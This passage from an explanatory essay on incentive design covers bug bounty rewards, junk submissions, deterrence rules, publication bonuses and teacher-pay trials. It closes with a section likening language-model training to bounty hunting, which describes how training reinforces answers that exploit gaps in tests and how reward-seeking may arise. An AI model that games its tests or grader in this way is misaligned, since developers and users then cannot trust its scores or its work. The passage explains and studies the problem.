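The top-tier figures correspond to six flaws in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months. With so few, the elasticity could be almost anything above 2, but even the low end is ten times the elasticity for all flaws. The interval for high-merit flaws is also wide and includes values below 1. The strong response did not extend to all serious flaws. Those rated high or critical in severity, a much larger group, increased by 5.6 a month, with an elasticity of only 0.26.

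There are other reasons to treat the elasticities as rough. The average payment depends on which flaws people find as well as on the posted reward. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76% even though Google hadn't changed the rewards. Google also redefined the columns of its reward table in July 2024, so some flaws that counted as top-tier afterwards might have been classified differently before. The merit ratings avoid that problem, but the reviewers who gave them knew about the new rewards.

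Google's payments for top-tier flaws rose from about $2,500 a month to $55,400, and it received three more of these flaws a month. If the higher pay caused the whole increase, each extra flaw cost about $17,600, including the extra Google paid for flaws it would have received anyway. That seems a good price for a flaw in one of Google's most sensitive systems.

Hunters diverted some of their attention from other flaws, much as you would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The share of flaws that were in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29% to 14%, and their number fell by about a third, even though many of the rewards for them had also gone up. People who had taken part before the change found fewer flaws in total but more of the valuable ones. The share of the least severe flaws did not shrink, so hunters seem to have moved to the valuable flaws from those of middling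 severity.

The number of people sending Google their first report each month did not rise noticeably. But the newcomers together found more than earlier newcomers had, because a few were very productive. Wang and colleagues suspect that these people switched from other work, perhaps from rival programmes. If so, some of Google's gain was another company's loss, and if every company raised its rewards at the same time, each would gain less than Google did.

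These results don't show how the number of junk reports changed, because the study counts only flaws that Google's engineers had confirmed, with duplicates removed. Most reports to the programme never lead to a confirmed flaw. If Google received 350 reports a month for its 35 flaws before the change, it could have received 480 or 2,000 a month for its 48 flaws afterwards, and the results would look the same. The count of newcomers is a partial exception, since it includes everyone who sent a first report, valid or not. It suggests that tripling the top reward did not attract many newcomers in 2024. But existing participants could each have sent more bad reports, and AI-written reports were not yet common that year. The number of newcomers grew in 2025, when Google's rewards and the new AI tools could both have attracted them.

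The number of confirmed flaws in the main programme kept rising through September 2025, but the number of top-tier and high-merit ones declined towards the end of that period, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones. Google has since changed its payments again. According to SecurityWeek, the 2026 rules may reduce payments for individual Chrome flaws, but a complete chain of attacks on the browser can still earn up to $250,000.

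### What doubling an ordinary bounty buys

Few payers can offer $100,000. *Hacking for good*, an earlier study by Sridhar and Ng (2021), covers more typical programmes. These ran on HackerOne, where one of the two worked, and together received more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. For the median programme, which got four valid reports a month, Sridhar and Ng estimate an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money, so small companies can run useful bounties on modest budgets.

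The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no data on severity. Severe flaws pay more and are rarer, so a programme whose hunters find them will show high payments and few reports, as if the money had little effect. Sridhar and Ng also did not adjust for reverse causation in the bounty itself, though they did for two other variables. A company may raise its rewards because reports are declining. HackerOne had found that payments rise as a programme ages, and in Sridhar and Ng's study older programmes received fewer valid reports.

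Still, the figure is close to the 0.21 that Wang and colleagues found for all flaws at Google. The payroll firm from earlier pays $500 for each of 12 real flaws a month. If it doubles the bounty and the elasticity is 0.2, it will receive nearly 14 flaws, and its payments will rise from $6,000 to about $13,800. Each extra flaw would then cost roughly $4,400, while the firm thinks a flaw is worth $2,500. Doubling the bounty would be a mistake even if it attracted no junk, because most of the extra money would go to people who would have reported their flaws for $500.

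Google's results suggest that it is cheaper to raise the reward only for the flaws that matter most. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that, in their experience, newcomers want exposure and hardly respond to price, while the best hunters have other offers and do respond. A company that raises all its rewards therefore pays more to many people whose behaviour won't change.

Like the Google study, this one counted only valid reports, but it also quotes a figure for invalid ones. Public programmes on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hunters as invitation-only programmes but received at least ten times as many invalid reports. The two kinds of programme differ in many ways, and the comparison is about who may enter rather than how much they earn. Still, it suggests that invalid reports can grow much faster than the number of hunters, so a study that leaves them out could miss most of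 the burden a change creates.

### Paid publications

Scientific journals do record what they reject. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan used such records from the journal *Science* in a 2011 study comparing countries that had introduced different rewards for publishing in leading journals. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not with more accepted papers. Career rewards, such as promotion, did better.

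If a journal accepts eight of the 100 papers a country's researchers send it, and a bonus then brings in 50 more papers but no more acceptances, their acceptance rate drops from 8% to just over 5%. The extra submissions cost the government or university nothing, since it pays the bonus only for the eight accepted papers. The journal's editors and reviewers have 50 more papers to read and no say in whether the bonus is offered. Volunteers at curl were in a similar position when outside funds paid the rewards.

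This is a correlation across countries, and governments that introduced bonuses were often changing much else in their universities. *Science* also has limited space, so a worldwide improvement in research would not raise the total number of papers it accepts. One country can still gain acceptances at the expense of others, but the countries that paid cash apparently did not.

The largest experiment with cash was in China, where universities began in the 1990s to pay researchers for papers in internationally indexed journals, with the amount depending on the journal. In a 2017 study of policies at 100 universities, Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu found that by 2016 the average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000, several times a typical academic's annual salary. China's output of papers grew enormously over these years, but it is unknown how much the bonuses contributed,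 because research spending and the number of scientists also grew enormously and promotion also depended on publishing.

In February 2020 the Chinese education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying cash for papers and to rely less on counts of indexed papers when judging researchers. Comparing publications before and after would not isolate the effect of ending the bonuses, because the pandemic disrupted research in the same month and the ministries changed the promotion rules at the same time. The curl case has a similar problem, since curl changed its platform and its reward together.

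Experts disagree about the direction of the effect in Australia. During the 1990s the government began to distribute part of universities' research money by a formula that counted publications and took little account of where they appeared. Linda Butler, a specialist in research statistics, reported in 2003 that Australia's share of the world's indexed papers had risen afterwards, with especially strong growth in journals with little influence, and that Australian papers had lost ground in citations. The case became a standard example of payment increasing quantity at the expense of quality.

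In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström re-examined the question and concluded that the citation impact of Australian research had improved along with the volume. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context, and other specialists debated how long a new formula takes to affect what people publish and how to compare citations across years. Both sides accept that output rose but disagree about its value, which they can observe only through citations, which are themselves a proxy. The case supports Goodhart's law much less strongly than its frequent retelling suggests, but it isn't a clear success for paying by volume either.

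### Paid test scores

Trials in schools give cleaner evidence because researchers can choose at random which schools get the bonus and then give pupils a test that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer ran such a trial in rural Kenya in the late 1990s and published the results in 2010. They picked 50 of 100 primary schools at random and offered the teachers there prizes worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary if their school did well, or improved a lot, on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam counted as low scorers, so schools could not gain by keeping weak pupils at home.

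Scores on the rewarded exams went up, but the gains did not last after the scheme ended, and scores on a separate exam with no prizes attached showed no clear improvement. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework, but they held more extra sessions to prepare pupils for the rewarded exams. That preparation could include useful things, such as teaching children not to leave questions blank. But if pupils had learned much more of the subject, their scores on the other exam should have risen too.

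In a trial published in 2011, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got a different result in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the average improvement of their own pupils in mathematics and language. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on the school's average, and the last 100 had no bonus. After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses were ahead of those in the schools without them by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. A lead of 0.27 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

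Some test questions looked like textbook exercises, and others required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, *k* seems to have been negative, at least between these subjects, perhaps because a child who reads better can learn more from a science book.

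Teachers in the Indian scheme, which did better, said they had set more homework and given extra lessons and practice tests. They were absent as often as before, so attendance doesn't explain the difference. The size of the payments doesn't explain it either, because the average Indian bonus was around 3% of a year's pay and a Kenyan prize was between about 2% and 4%.

Several differences in design might matter. Indian teachers earned more for each further point of improvement, whereas Kenyan schools had to do well against other schools to win anything. The Indian tests included questions that were hard to drill for. The trials also took place in different school systems, with very different teacher training and class sizes, and two trials can't separate all these causes. Neither trial measured curiosity or creative thinking, which critics of test-based pay feared teachers would neglect.

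### What separates the good results from the bad

The most important factor seems to be how hard the measured result is to fake. The windscreen firm could see whether a job was done, Google's engineers confirmed each flaw, and the Indian tests contained questions that pupils could answer only if they understood the material. At Sears, customers couldn't tell a necessary repair from an unnecessary one. The Kenyan exams seem to have been in between, because preparing for them could raise scores more than knowledge.

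Strict checking isn't enough, though, because more submissions mean more work for the checkers. *Science* checks submissions about as strictly as any journal, and the cash bonuses still increased its workload for no visible benefit. A payer who does or funds the checking will notice when a higher reward attracts too many bad claims, and can lower it again. A government that pays for accepted papers doesn't get that warning, and neither does a fund that pays for flaws that volunteers have confirmed.

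It also helps if the reward rises with the value of each result. Google raised its top reward by $70,000 and its lowest ones by very little, and hunters moved towards the flaws it most wanted. Australia's formula paid about the same for a paper in a minor journal as for one in a leading journal. Whatever happened to quality there, the formula gave nobody a reason to improve it. Differences in reward also tempt people to exaggerate, as curl found when everyone who sent in a report called their flaw critical, so they work only if the payer judges severity for itself.

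Paying for some work does not necessarily harm the work left unpaid. The Indian results are good evidence against assuming that it does, though the fall in reports about Google's ordinary applications is some evidence that it can. Finding out requires looking at the unpaid work. In the school trials, researchers could do this because they had planned for an exam without prizes in Kenya and subjects without a bonus in India.

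Bug bounty studies have nothing comparable. An equivalent would be a regular audit of the same software by people whose pay doesn't depend on what they find, and a count of the reports that triage rejected. Wang and colleagues leave open whether Google's own engineers and tools would have found the same valuable flaws anyway. If they would have, the higher rewards gave Google some extra time to fix the flaws before an attacker found them. That may be worth a lot, but less than finding 20 flaws that nobody else would have found.

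## Which rule changes reduce junk submissions, and what do they cost?

When a report costs 50 cents to prepare and a valid one earns $500, sending reports is profitable if more than one in a thousand is valid. Bounty programmes have tried to discourage junk by paying less, charging for failed reports, limiting who may submit and demanding better proof. Nearly all of these rules also turn away some people who would have reported real flaws, and very few programmes have published figures from before and after a change.

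### Cutting the reward

Ending payment, as curl did, requires no new systems. It removes the reward *R* from the sender's rule but leaves the other motives, which are more likely to be enough for a report that costs 50 cents to produce than for one that takes an hour. According to Oyama and colleagues, Stenberg had acknowledged in 2025 that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled professionals.

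A partial cut also deters reports that take more work more than it deters junk. If the payroll firm halves its bounty to $250, a report that takes an hour needs a 24% chance of acceptance to be worth submitting, instead of 12%. For a report that costs 50 cents to produce, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which will hardly stop anyone.

GitHub, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in its own site, cut rewards in the public programme and pays proven hunters more. Under the rules in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), which apply to reports from 27 July, the public programme pays from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. An invitation-only tier pays from $1,000 to $30,000 or more. To qualify for that tier, a hunter needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The scheme still rewards some volume, although GitHub says that hunters won't earn more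 by submitting more, because seven low-severity findings are enough to qualify and each one after that pays four times as much.

GitHub also stopped paying cash for reports that lead to a small fix but show no significant risk, and now gives branded merchandise instead, according to its *Raising the bar*. GitHub gives the merchandise only after deciding that a report justified a change, whereas people could earn Hacktoberfest's T-shirts, which attracted plenty of junk, as long as their submissions weren't rejected.

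### Deposits and fees

Suppose the sender puts down a deposit *D*, which the payer returns if it accepts the report and keeps if it rejects it. The sender expects to gain

*p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *c*,

and so sends the report only when

*p* > (*c* + *D*) / (*R* + *D*).

With a $20 deposit, a report that costs 50 cents to produce needs a 3.9% chance of acceptance to be worth sending. A deposit of about $68 raises that threshold back to 12%, its level when every report took an hour. The table compares these deposits with a smaller reward and with a non-refundable fee.

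| Rule | Threshold if a report costs $0.50 | Threshold if a report costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 reward, no deposit | 0.1% | 12% |
| $250 reward, no deposit | 0.2% | 24% |
| $500 reward, $20 deposit | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| $500 reward, $20 fee | 4.1% | 16% |
| $500 reward, $68 deposit | 12.1% | 22.5% |

Restoring the old 12% threshold would be a mistake for the payroll firm, because it gains from reading some reports that are less likely to be valid. If it keeps $20 from every rejected sender, it breaks even on a report with a 4% chance of being valid. Among reports that cost little to produce, a $20 deposit therefore stops almost exactly those that would lose the firm money. Someone with 1,000 findings, each with a 0.2% chance, could expect to make $500 without the deposit and lose about $19,500 with it. A sender who is wrongly convinced that a finding is real will still pay the deposit, though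 losing $20 may make them more careful next time.

Cantina, a platform that serves cryptocurrency projects, lets programmes ask for a deposit and gives $10 and $100 as examples. Hunters lose the deposit only if their report was low-effort or AI-generated. They get it back for valid reports and for ordinary rejections, such as a report on a product outside the programme. This is milder than the rule the formula assumes, under which every rejected report loses its deposit. If a sender loses the deposit on a fraction *q* of their rejected reports, a deposit of *D* deters them only as much as *q* × *D* would under the stricter rule. *q* should be low for careful hunters and high for junk senders, provided that reviewers can tell them apart. Whether a report is AI-generated is now a poor test, since nearly everyone who reports to curl uses AI to some degree.

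The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an honest mistake. He concedes that this violates the traditional ethos of bug bounties and that people may argue over what counts as honest. If the arguments get out of hand, he would replace the deposit with a fee that the programme may return at its discretion. He also warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of vulnerabilities, collect the deposits and refuse to pay any rewards. A reader replied that forfeited deposits could go to charity, which would at least stop programmes from profiting by rejecting reports.

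The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, avoids that conflict of interest by requiring hunters to "burn" (permanently destroy) a small amount of the currency before submitting a report. The foundation gains nothing from a rejection, but it also receives nothing towards the cost of triage. Hunters get no refund, even for valid reports. The foundation warns on its submission form that replies will probably take several days because of a large increase in reports. That increase may have come before the fee, so the warning isn't evidence that the fee failed.

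A fixed sum is also a greater burden for some people than for others. A hundred dollars is a lot for a student in a poor country but trivial for a security firm that wants triage verdicts to train its AI. Oyama and colleagues add that deposits are harder for people without conventional banking. Someone who finds a flaw by chance and only wants to warn the company is unlikely to pay to report it, so a company that charges for submissions needs a free route for reports that don't seek a reward.

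Laszka and colleagues mention a 2002 proposal to charge testers for the cost of processing their reports, and said in 2016 that nobody did this because it would keep too many people away. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl would charge the senders of AI slop if it could, but he later decided that handling the payments would be too much trouble. Cantina's instructions suggest he was right, since staff have to recover a deposit by hand if a hunter sends it over the wrong network or in the wrong currency.

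### Caps and track records

A cap on the number of reports doesn't change the odds that any single report will earn a payment, but it gives a sender who has 20 findings and can submit only one a reason to work out which is best. Immunefi, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency projects, limits new accounts to one report every 24 hours until they have earned a payment, according to Oyama and colleagues. A new account can still send 30 reports a month, and someone with several accounts can send more.

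Code4rena's *Signal metrics* describes a stricter system for its auditing contests, in which many people examine the same code. The cap depends on what share of the findings a hunter submitted as medium or high risk were valid.

| Valid share so far | Submissions per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
|---|---|---|
| No score yet, or under 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 2 | 10 |
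| 40% or more | 10 | Unlimited |

A hunter gets a score only after three such submissions, so an unverified newcomer has to enter at least three contests. A talented newcomer who finds five serious flaws in the first contest can report only one of them. People in the top 50 on certain rival platforms can ask Code4rena for a higher limit. The score also leaves out findings that judges downgrade to low risk, so a hunter can overstate the severity of those findings without lowering their score. Code4rena expects to change this.

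Other platforms let people submit but delay payment or exclude those with bad records. Under Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria*, hunters in its contests received no money until they had made two valid submissions and at least 20% of their submissions were valid. Sherlock then paid them everything it owed. It required two valid submissions because people could otherwise open any number of accounts, send one finding from each and hope that a few would earn money.

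A percentage threshold lets hunters with good records send some junk. A hunter with 10 valid submissions out of 40 could send ten worthless ones before dropping to 20%. HackerOne's reputation points allow junk in a different way. According to Zheng and colleagues, a hunter gains 7 points for a resolved report, loses 5 for one closed as "not applicable", and loses 10 for spam. There is no penalty for a report closed as "informative", meaning it was useful but required no security fix. A hunter can report any number of harmless quirks without losing points, as long as reviewers close the reports as "informative".

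HackerOne also gives hunters a quality score called Signal, and programmes can set a minimum. GitHub introduced a minimum in July 2026 but lets people who don't meet it make up to four submissions to establish a record. Node.js at first allowed newcomers a limited number of submissions too, but since 19 February 2026 it has accepted none from them through HackerOne. They have to contact the security team on Slack, a chat service, instead. A first-time hunter who finds a serious flaw can still report it, but has to find the right person to message.

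The best evidence that such rules work is still HackerOne's own report that they roughly halved the share of its submissions that were invalid. But a fall in that share doesn't show how many real reports a platform lost. For example, a rule that stopped all the junk and half the real reports would bring the invalid share to zero.

Laszka and colleagues compared three of these policies in their model of how much hunters check: a minimum accuracy, a limit on the number of reports, and what they called a validation reward, which deducted money for each invalid report. With a single type of hunter who was good at checking, the best version of each policy raised the organisation's gain by 70%, 55% and 69% respectively. When they added a second type who took eight times as long to check the same findings, the improvements dropped to 31%, 13% and 52%.

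The deduction did best when there were two types of hunter, because each type could decide how much checking was worthwhile. A single accuracy threshold holds both to the same standard, however hard they find it to meet. The limit on reports was easy to set wrongly. A slightly loose limit achieved little, while one that was too tight discouraged the search for real flaws and left the organisation worse off than with no rule. None of the policies helped when the bounty was low.

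In the model's equations, the deduction is the same as a deposit lost on rejection. In practice, a programme can't deduct money from people it has never paid, and they send much of the junk, so it has to take their money in advance. Sherlock's history also conflicts with the model's ranking. Its contests used to charge a penalty for invalid submissions, but in 2023 Sherlock replaced the penalty with the accuracy threshold, without explaining why the penalty had fallen short. Sherlock has since retired those contests, but its *Platform Rules* for bug bounties still refer to a deposit, which hunters lose if the flaw was already public.

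### Bans and identity checks

A ban deters only people whose accounts are worth keeping. The people curl banned could open new accounts the next day. Immunefi threatens permanent bans for spam, but it has the same problem with anyone who has no record to lose.

In March 2026 Bugcrowd introduced permanent bans for "submission farming", or sending reports in bulk in the hope that some will pay. It also began reviewing any account with ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if the sender relied on AI without checking. Someone whose reports each have a 0.2% chance of being valid has a 98% chance of getting ten invalid in a row. But if about 15% of newcomers' reports are accepted, as Intigriti suggests, roughly one in five newcomers would also fail with their first ten. The review is meant to tell the two groups apart, but it takes staff time.

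Bugcrowd then found people using several accounts to get around its bans. In May it began requiring everyone, including existing members, to verify their identity before submitting to the bounty programmes it manages. It also limited how many reports a low-performing account can have waiting for triage, and added a test to confirm that a human is submitting. It gave no figures for the effect of these changes.

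Identity checks make bans and caps much harder to evade, so they probably matter more than the exact length of a suspension. But they also exclude people who can't or won't show identification. Oyama and colleagues note that the checks shut out hunters in some countries altogether, and other hunters may prefer anonymity because they fear legal trouble. Bugcrowd still lets unverified people report to its disclosure programmes, where it expects newcomers to gain experience.

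### Working demonstrations

In May 2026 GitHub began requiring bounty reports to include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. A report is incomplete if it only says that a flaw "could lead to" harm. GitHub welcomes AI tools but holds submitters responsible for checking the tools' output.

In principle, requiring a demonstration is better targeted than a deposit, because hunters can usually demonstrate real flaws but can't demonstrate imaginary ones. But someone has to confirm that the demonstration works, and a reviewer who skims a bad report will probably skim its demonstration too. The false HTTP/3 report to curl came with a demonstration, and disproving the report still took far too long. A reader who had seen hundreds of submissions to a security contest told Cohen that chatbots often supply a simulation that is hard to follow.

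A stronger rule requires a demonstration the payer can run on its own machines. The Ethereum Foundation wants most attacks to work on a small private copy of its network, and rejects demonstrations that only test a piece of code in isolation. It also publishes its checklist in a form AI agents can read, so a hunter's agent can apply it before submitting anything.

Running demonstrations automatically would help the payer even if the valid share stayed the same. If it cut the payroll firm's average cost of handling a report from $100 to $10, the firm would break even at a valid share of 0.5% instead of 5%. In its bad month, with 400 reports and 16 real flaws, it would have gained $28,000 instead of losing $8,000. Setting up the system costs money, though, and many flaws don't produce a crash that a machine can detect.

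Some real flaws are also impossible to demonstrate safely. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that anyone could have used. Triage staff closed the reports without payment because they contained no proof of exploitation. Oyama and colleagues write that getting that proof would have meant carrying out an attack. A strict demonstration rule therefore penalises hunters for stopping where the law and most bounty policies require.

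### Paying for fixes

In 2013 Google launched Patch Rewards, a programme that paid for changes that made open-source software more secure, rather than for reports of flaws. It paid only after the project had accepted a change, so a sender had to understand the code well enough to improve it and persuade its maintainers that the improvement was worth having.

This approach suits the problem that curl had in 2026, when most reports described real problems but there were too many to fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI makes unconfirmed findings easy to produce, so the bottleneck moves to checking, patching and releasing. It expects complete packages, with evidence, tests and a proposed fix, to become more valuable. Paying for those would give hunters a reason to do some of the work that now falls on maintainers.

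Paying only for fixes wouldn't necessarily reduce junk, because AI can write a patch as easily as a report. Maintainers would still have to read each patch, and a bad patch accepted by mistake can do more damage than a bad report, as one of OSS Scanner's proposals to curl would have done. The rule also excludes people who are good at finding flaws but not at fixing them, and it can't work for products whose code outsiders can't see.

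### Automated triage

Russchen's *Double your signal, double your fun* describes a HackerOne filter in which a program flagged doubtful reports and an analyst looked at each one before dismissing it. HackerOne said the filter raised the share of useful reports by 30 to 40 percentage points at the first few customers, but those are the company's own figures for a product it was promoting. AI might reduce the work of rejecting reports as well as the work of writing them, but with this filter analysts still did much of the reading.

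GPT-5 would have been a poor substitute for those analysts. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, it caught only about 28% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected 9% of the valid ones. It judged 82% of the reports correctly, but a program that accepted every report would have scored 86%, because that share of the collection was valid. An older and much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on past HackerOne decisions, did better and caught 43% of the invalid reports.

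The researchers sorted past rejections of information-disclosure reports, a common kind, by the reason for rejection. When they gave GPT-5 the three most similar past reports alongside each new one, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it rejected slightly fewer valid ones. Adding a list of the products each programme covered made the results worse.

If the payroll firm had used GPT-5 alone to filter the 400 reports from its bad month, at these rates it would have read 285 of them and roughly broken even. With the examples added, it would have read about 70 and come out about $21,600 ahead. Either way, it would have missed about two of the 16 real flaws. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the filter and assumes that the filter would work equally well on a flood of AI-written reports, which may differ a lot from the mostly valid reports in the study.

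A system that can build the program and try the attack has much better evidence than GPT-5 had, so these results are a poor guide to how well AI can triage reports with such tools. Bugcrowd uses AI for the more modest job of prioritising reports, spotting duplicates and sending each report to the right person. The company advises against rejecting reports for looking AI-written, because detection is unreliable and some of the best research now uses AI.

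Human reviewers may favour hunters with a good record, and Zheng and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for this. Among reports that their trained model would have rejected, reviewers had accepted 59% of those from hunters with high reputation scores and 31% of those from hunters with low scores. But the model had no information about who wrote a report or what its attachments contained. If experienced hunters are right more often, more of the reports that the model wrongly rejects will come from them, even if every reviewer is impartial. If there is some favouritism as well, newcomers under a track-record rule get fewer attempts and face harsher judgement from reviewers.

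### When careful hunters leave

Deposits, caps and demands for proof all make bug hunting more trouble, but they don't affect criminals, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues modelled how this affects the payer, with hunters and attackers racing to find the same severe flaws. The payer pays a bounty if a hunter gets there first and suffers a break-in if an attacker does. Each person's chance of winning depends on their effort compared with everyone else's. The model combines all the trouble caused by the rules into a single amount, called friction. Hunters join only while their expected winnings, minus the effort of searching, at least equal the friction.

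In the main example there are 10 attackers, a break-in costs the payer 30 units, and the bounty is 20.46. When friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750, the number of hunters falls from 25.81 to 8.79. The example uses friction levels chosen to produce a large fall, so the result isn't a forecast. The remaining hunters search harder because they have fewer rivals, but not enough to make up for those who left. The payer spends less on bounties and triage but suffers more break-ins.

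Whether the payer gains overall depends on its triage burden, which in this model means the cost of handling the reports that one unit of searching produces.

| Triage burden | Change in the payer's total cost when friction rises |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | −2.17 |

Friction changes from harmful to helpful when the triage burden reaches about 0.211. The burden isn't measured in dollars per report, so a company can't look up which side of this threshold it is on. The threshold assumes that a break-in causes a loss of 30 units. It falls to 0.118 if the loss is 10 units and rises to 0.849 if the loss is 100. Payers with the most to lose from an attack therefore need a much heavier triage burden before friction is worth it.

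These results assume that the payer leaves its bounty unchanged. A payer that keeps adjusting the bounty to its best level never gains from friction in the main example, because if it wants fewer hunters, it can offer less without making the rest do extra work. At a triage burden of 0.2, the payer does best by raising the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67, but even then only 42% of the hunters stay.

The model's biggest omission is junk submissions. Every report in it comes from a real search by a skilled hunter, so friction can only save the effort of reading honest work. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the benefit the rules were meant to bring. The model therefore can't show that deposits or caps are a bad idea, only that they have a drawback that is easy to overlook. It may also exaggerate that drawback. Its attackers win most of the races, whereas real criminals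 exploit only a few per cent of known flaws, and hunters and attackers may often be looking for different things. With less successful attackers, the turning point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20.

A platform could easily miss the harm. In the main example, the software becomes less safe, but each remaining hunter's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so average success and earnings go up.

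The payer can use its own records to check roughly whether a rule helped. It multiplies the drop in valid severe reports by the cost of a break-in, then compares the result with what the rule saved on triage and bounties. If the savings are larger, the rule helped, even if attackers found every flaw that hunters no longer reported. If a new rule saves the payroll firm $30,000 a month but leaves it with two fewer severe reports, the rule is certain to have helped only if a break-in would cost less than $15,000. Losing the salary database would cost far more than that, so the firm would have to estimate how many of the missing flaws attackers will find, which it can't do from its records.

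## How does a trained model resemble a bounty hunter, and where does the likeness fail?

Engineers who train a language model have a problem much like the payroll firm's. They want helpful answers or programs that work well, but they can't fully specify either, so they train the model to maximise a score. How far the lessons of bounties apply depends on how that training works.

### How training makes high scores more likely

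A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities using a *reward function*, a rule that scores each answer. The rule may be an automated test that runs a program and checks its output, or it may be a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

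GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them and averages the scores. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become slightly more likely and answers like the rest slightly less likely. It repeats this with other questions many thousands of times.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two of them pass the test. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and each passing program scores 0.75 above it. Training then makes programs like those two more likely. If one of them passed only because of a gap in the test, training reinforces it as strongly as the one that works.

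A behaviour spreads faster if it is already common. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows in each round by

constant × share of answers showing the behaviour × their average advantage,

where the advantage is how far an answer scores above its group's average, relative to the spread of scores. A trick that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 units. A behaviour found in 40% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.2 units, ten times as much. A rare trick therefore spreads slowly at first and speeds up as it becomes more common, while one that never appears gives training nothing to reinforce. The report's developers fitted the constant on a single training run. Their equation for the growth of the score then predicted the gains across 318 runs quite well, with a correlation of 0.79.

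### What corresponds to what

| Bounty programme | Model training |
|---|---|
| Hunter | Model |
| Report | Answer |
| Payout | Score from the reward function |
| Triage | Reward model or automated test |
| Accepted junk | Bad answer with a high score |
| Rejected junk | Bad answer with a low score |

The relative importance of the last two rows differs between bounty programmes and training. Most of curl's trouble in 2025 came from reading junk that the maintainers then rejected. In training, a bad answer with a low score uses only a little computing time, and it even helps, since training makes similar answers less likely. The serious harm comes from bad answers that score well. In this respect, training is more like the rat bounty in Hanoi, where officials paid for the tails of rats that were still alive, than like curl's programme. Scoring well by means the designers did not want is usually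 called *reward hacking*.

When answers take little effort to score, errors in the test also have more chances to matter. If a test wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand, a person might never find the flaw, but a long training run samples far more than a thousand answers and reinforces any that pass, including the bad ones.

### Where the likeness fails

A bounty hunter chooses to send a doubtful report, but a model can pick up a trick in training without greed or intent. Motives play no part in the rule for how a behaviour spreads, so a trick can spread even if the model has no idea that it is being scored. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between score and true value is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimiser's intent.

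Training may still produce something like intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. This strategy would score well under almost any reward function. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because a trick that exploits one test doesn't work on the others.

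Training also changes a single model, whereas a bounty attracts many people who can come and go. If one hunter discovers that a certain kind of junk gets paid, the others carry on as before until they hear about it. When training rewards a trick, it changes the model that writes all later answers, which affects everyone who uses the finished model. If scoring is so strict that all eight programs fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

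A bounty hunter has to weigh the likely reward against the work of preparing a report, but training doesn't penalise a model's effort unless the designers add a penalty, for instance for long answers. To be reinforced, an answer only has to score better than the model's other answers to the same question. A trick that passes the test 10% of the time will die out if the model's honest attempts pass half the time, but training will reinforce the same trick on a task where honest attempts almost never pass. Hacking is therefore likely to be more common on tasks that are too hard for the model.

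Finally, a bounty programme can change only its rules, but designers can also change the agent. They choose the model that reinforcement learning starts from, and if a trick is half as common in that model, its first gain is half as large. The research group Geodesic illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

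Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed in his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that a measure can fail in at least four ways when people optimise for it. He illustrated each one with height as a guide to basketball ability. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the payroll firm gives a prize to whichever of 100 reports triage rated most severe. The winning flaw is probably less severe than its rating, because an overrated report is more likely to come top. The same thing happens when a reward model picks the best of 100 answers. In both cases the top-rated option is still the best choice, but the chooser should expect it to be worse than its score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects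 that this is ordinary error, and that the name "Goodhart's law" should be kept for things going unexpectedly wrong.

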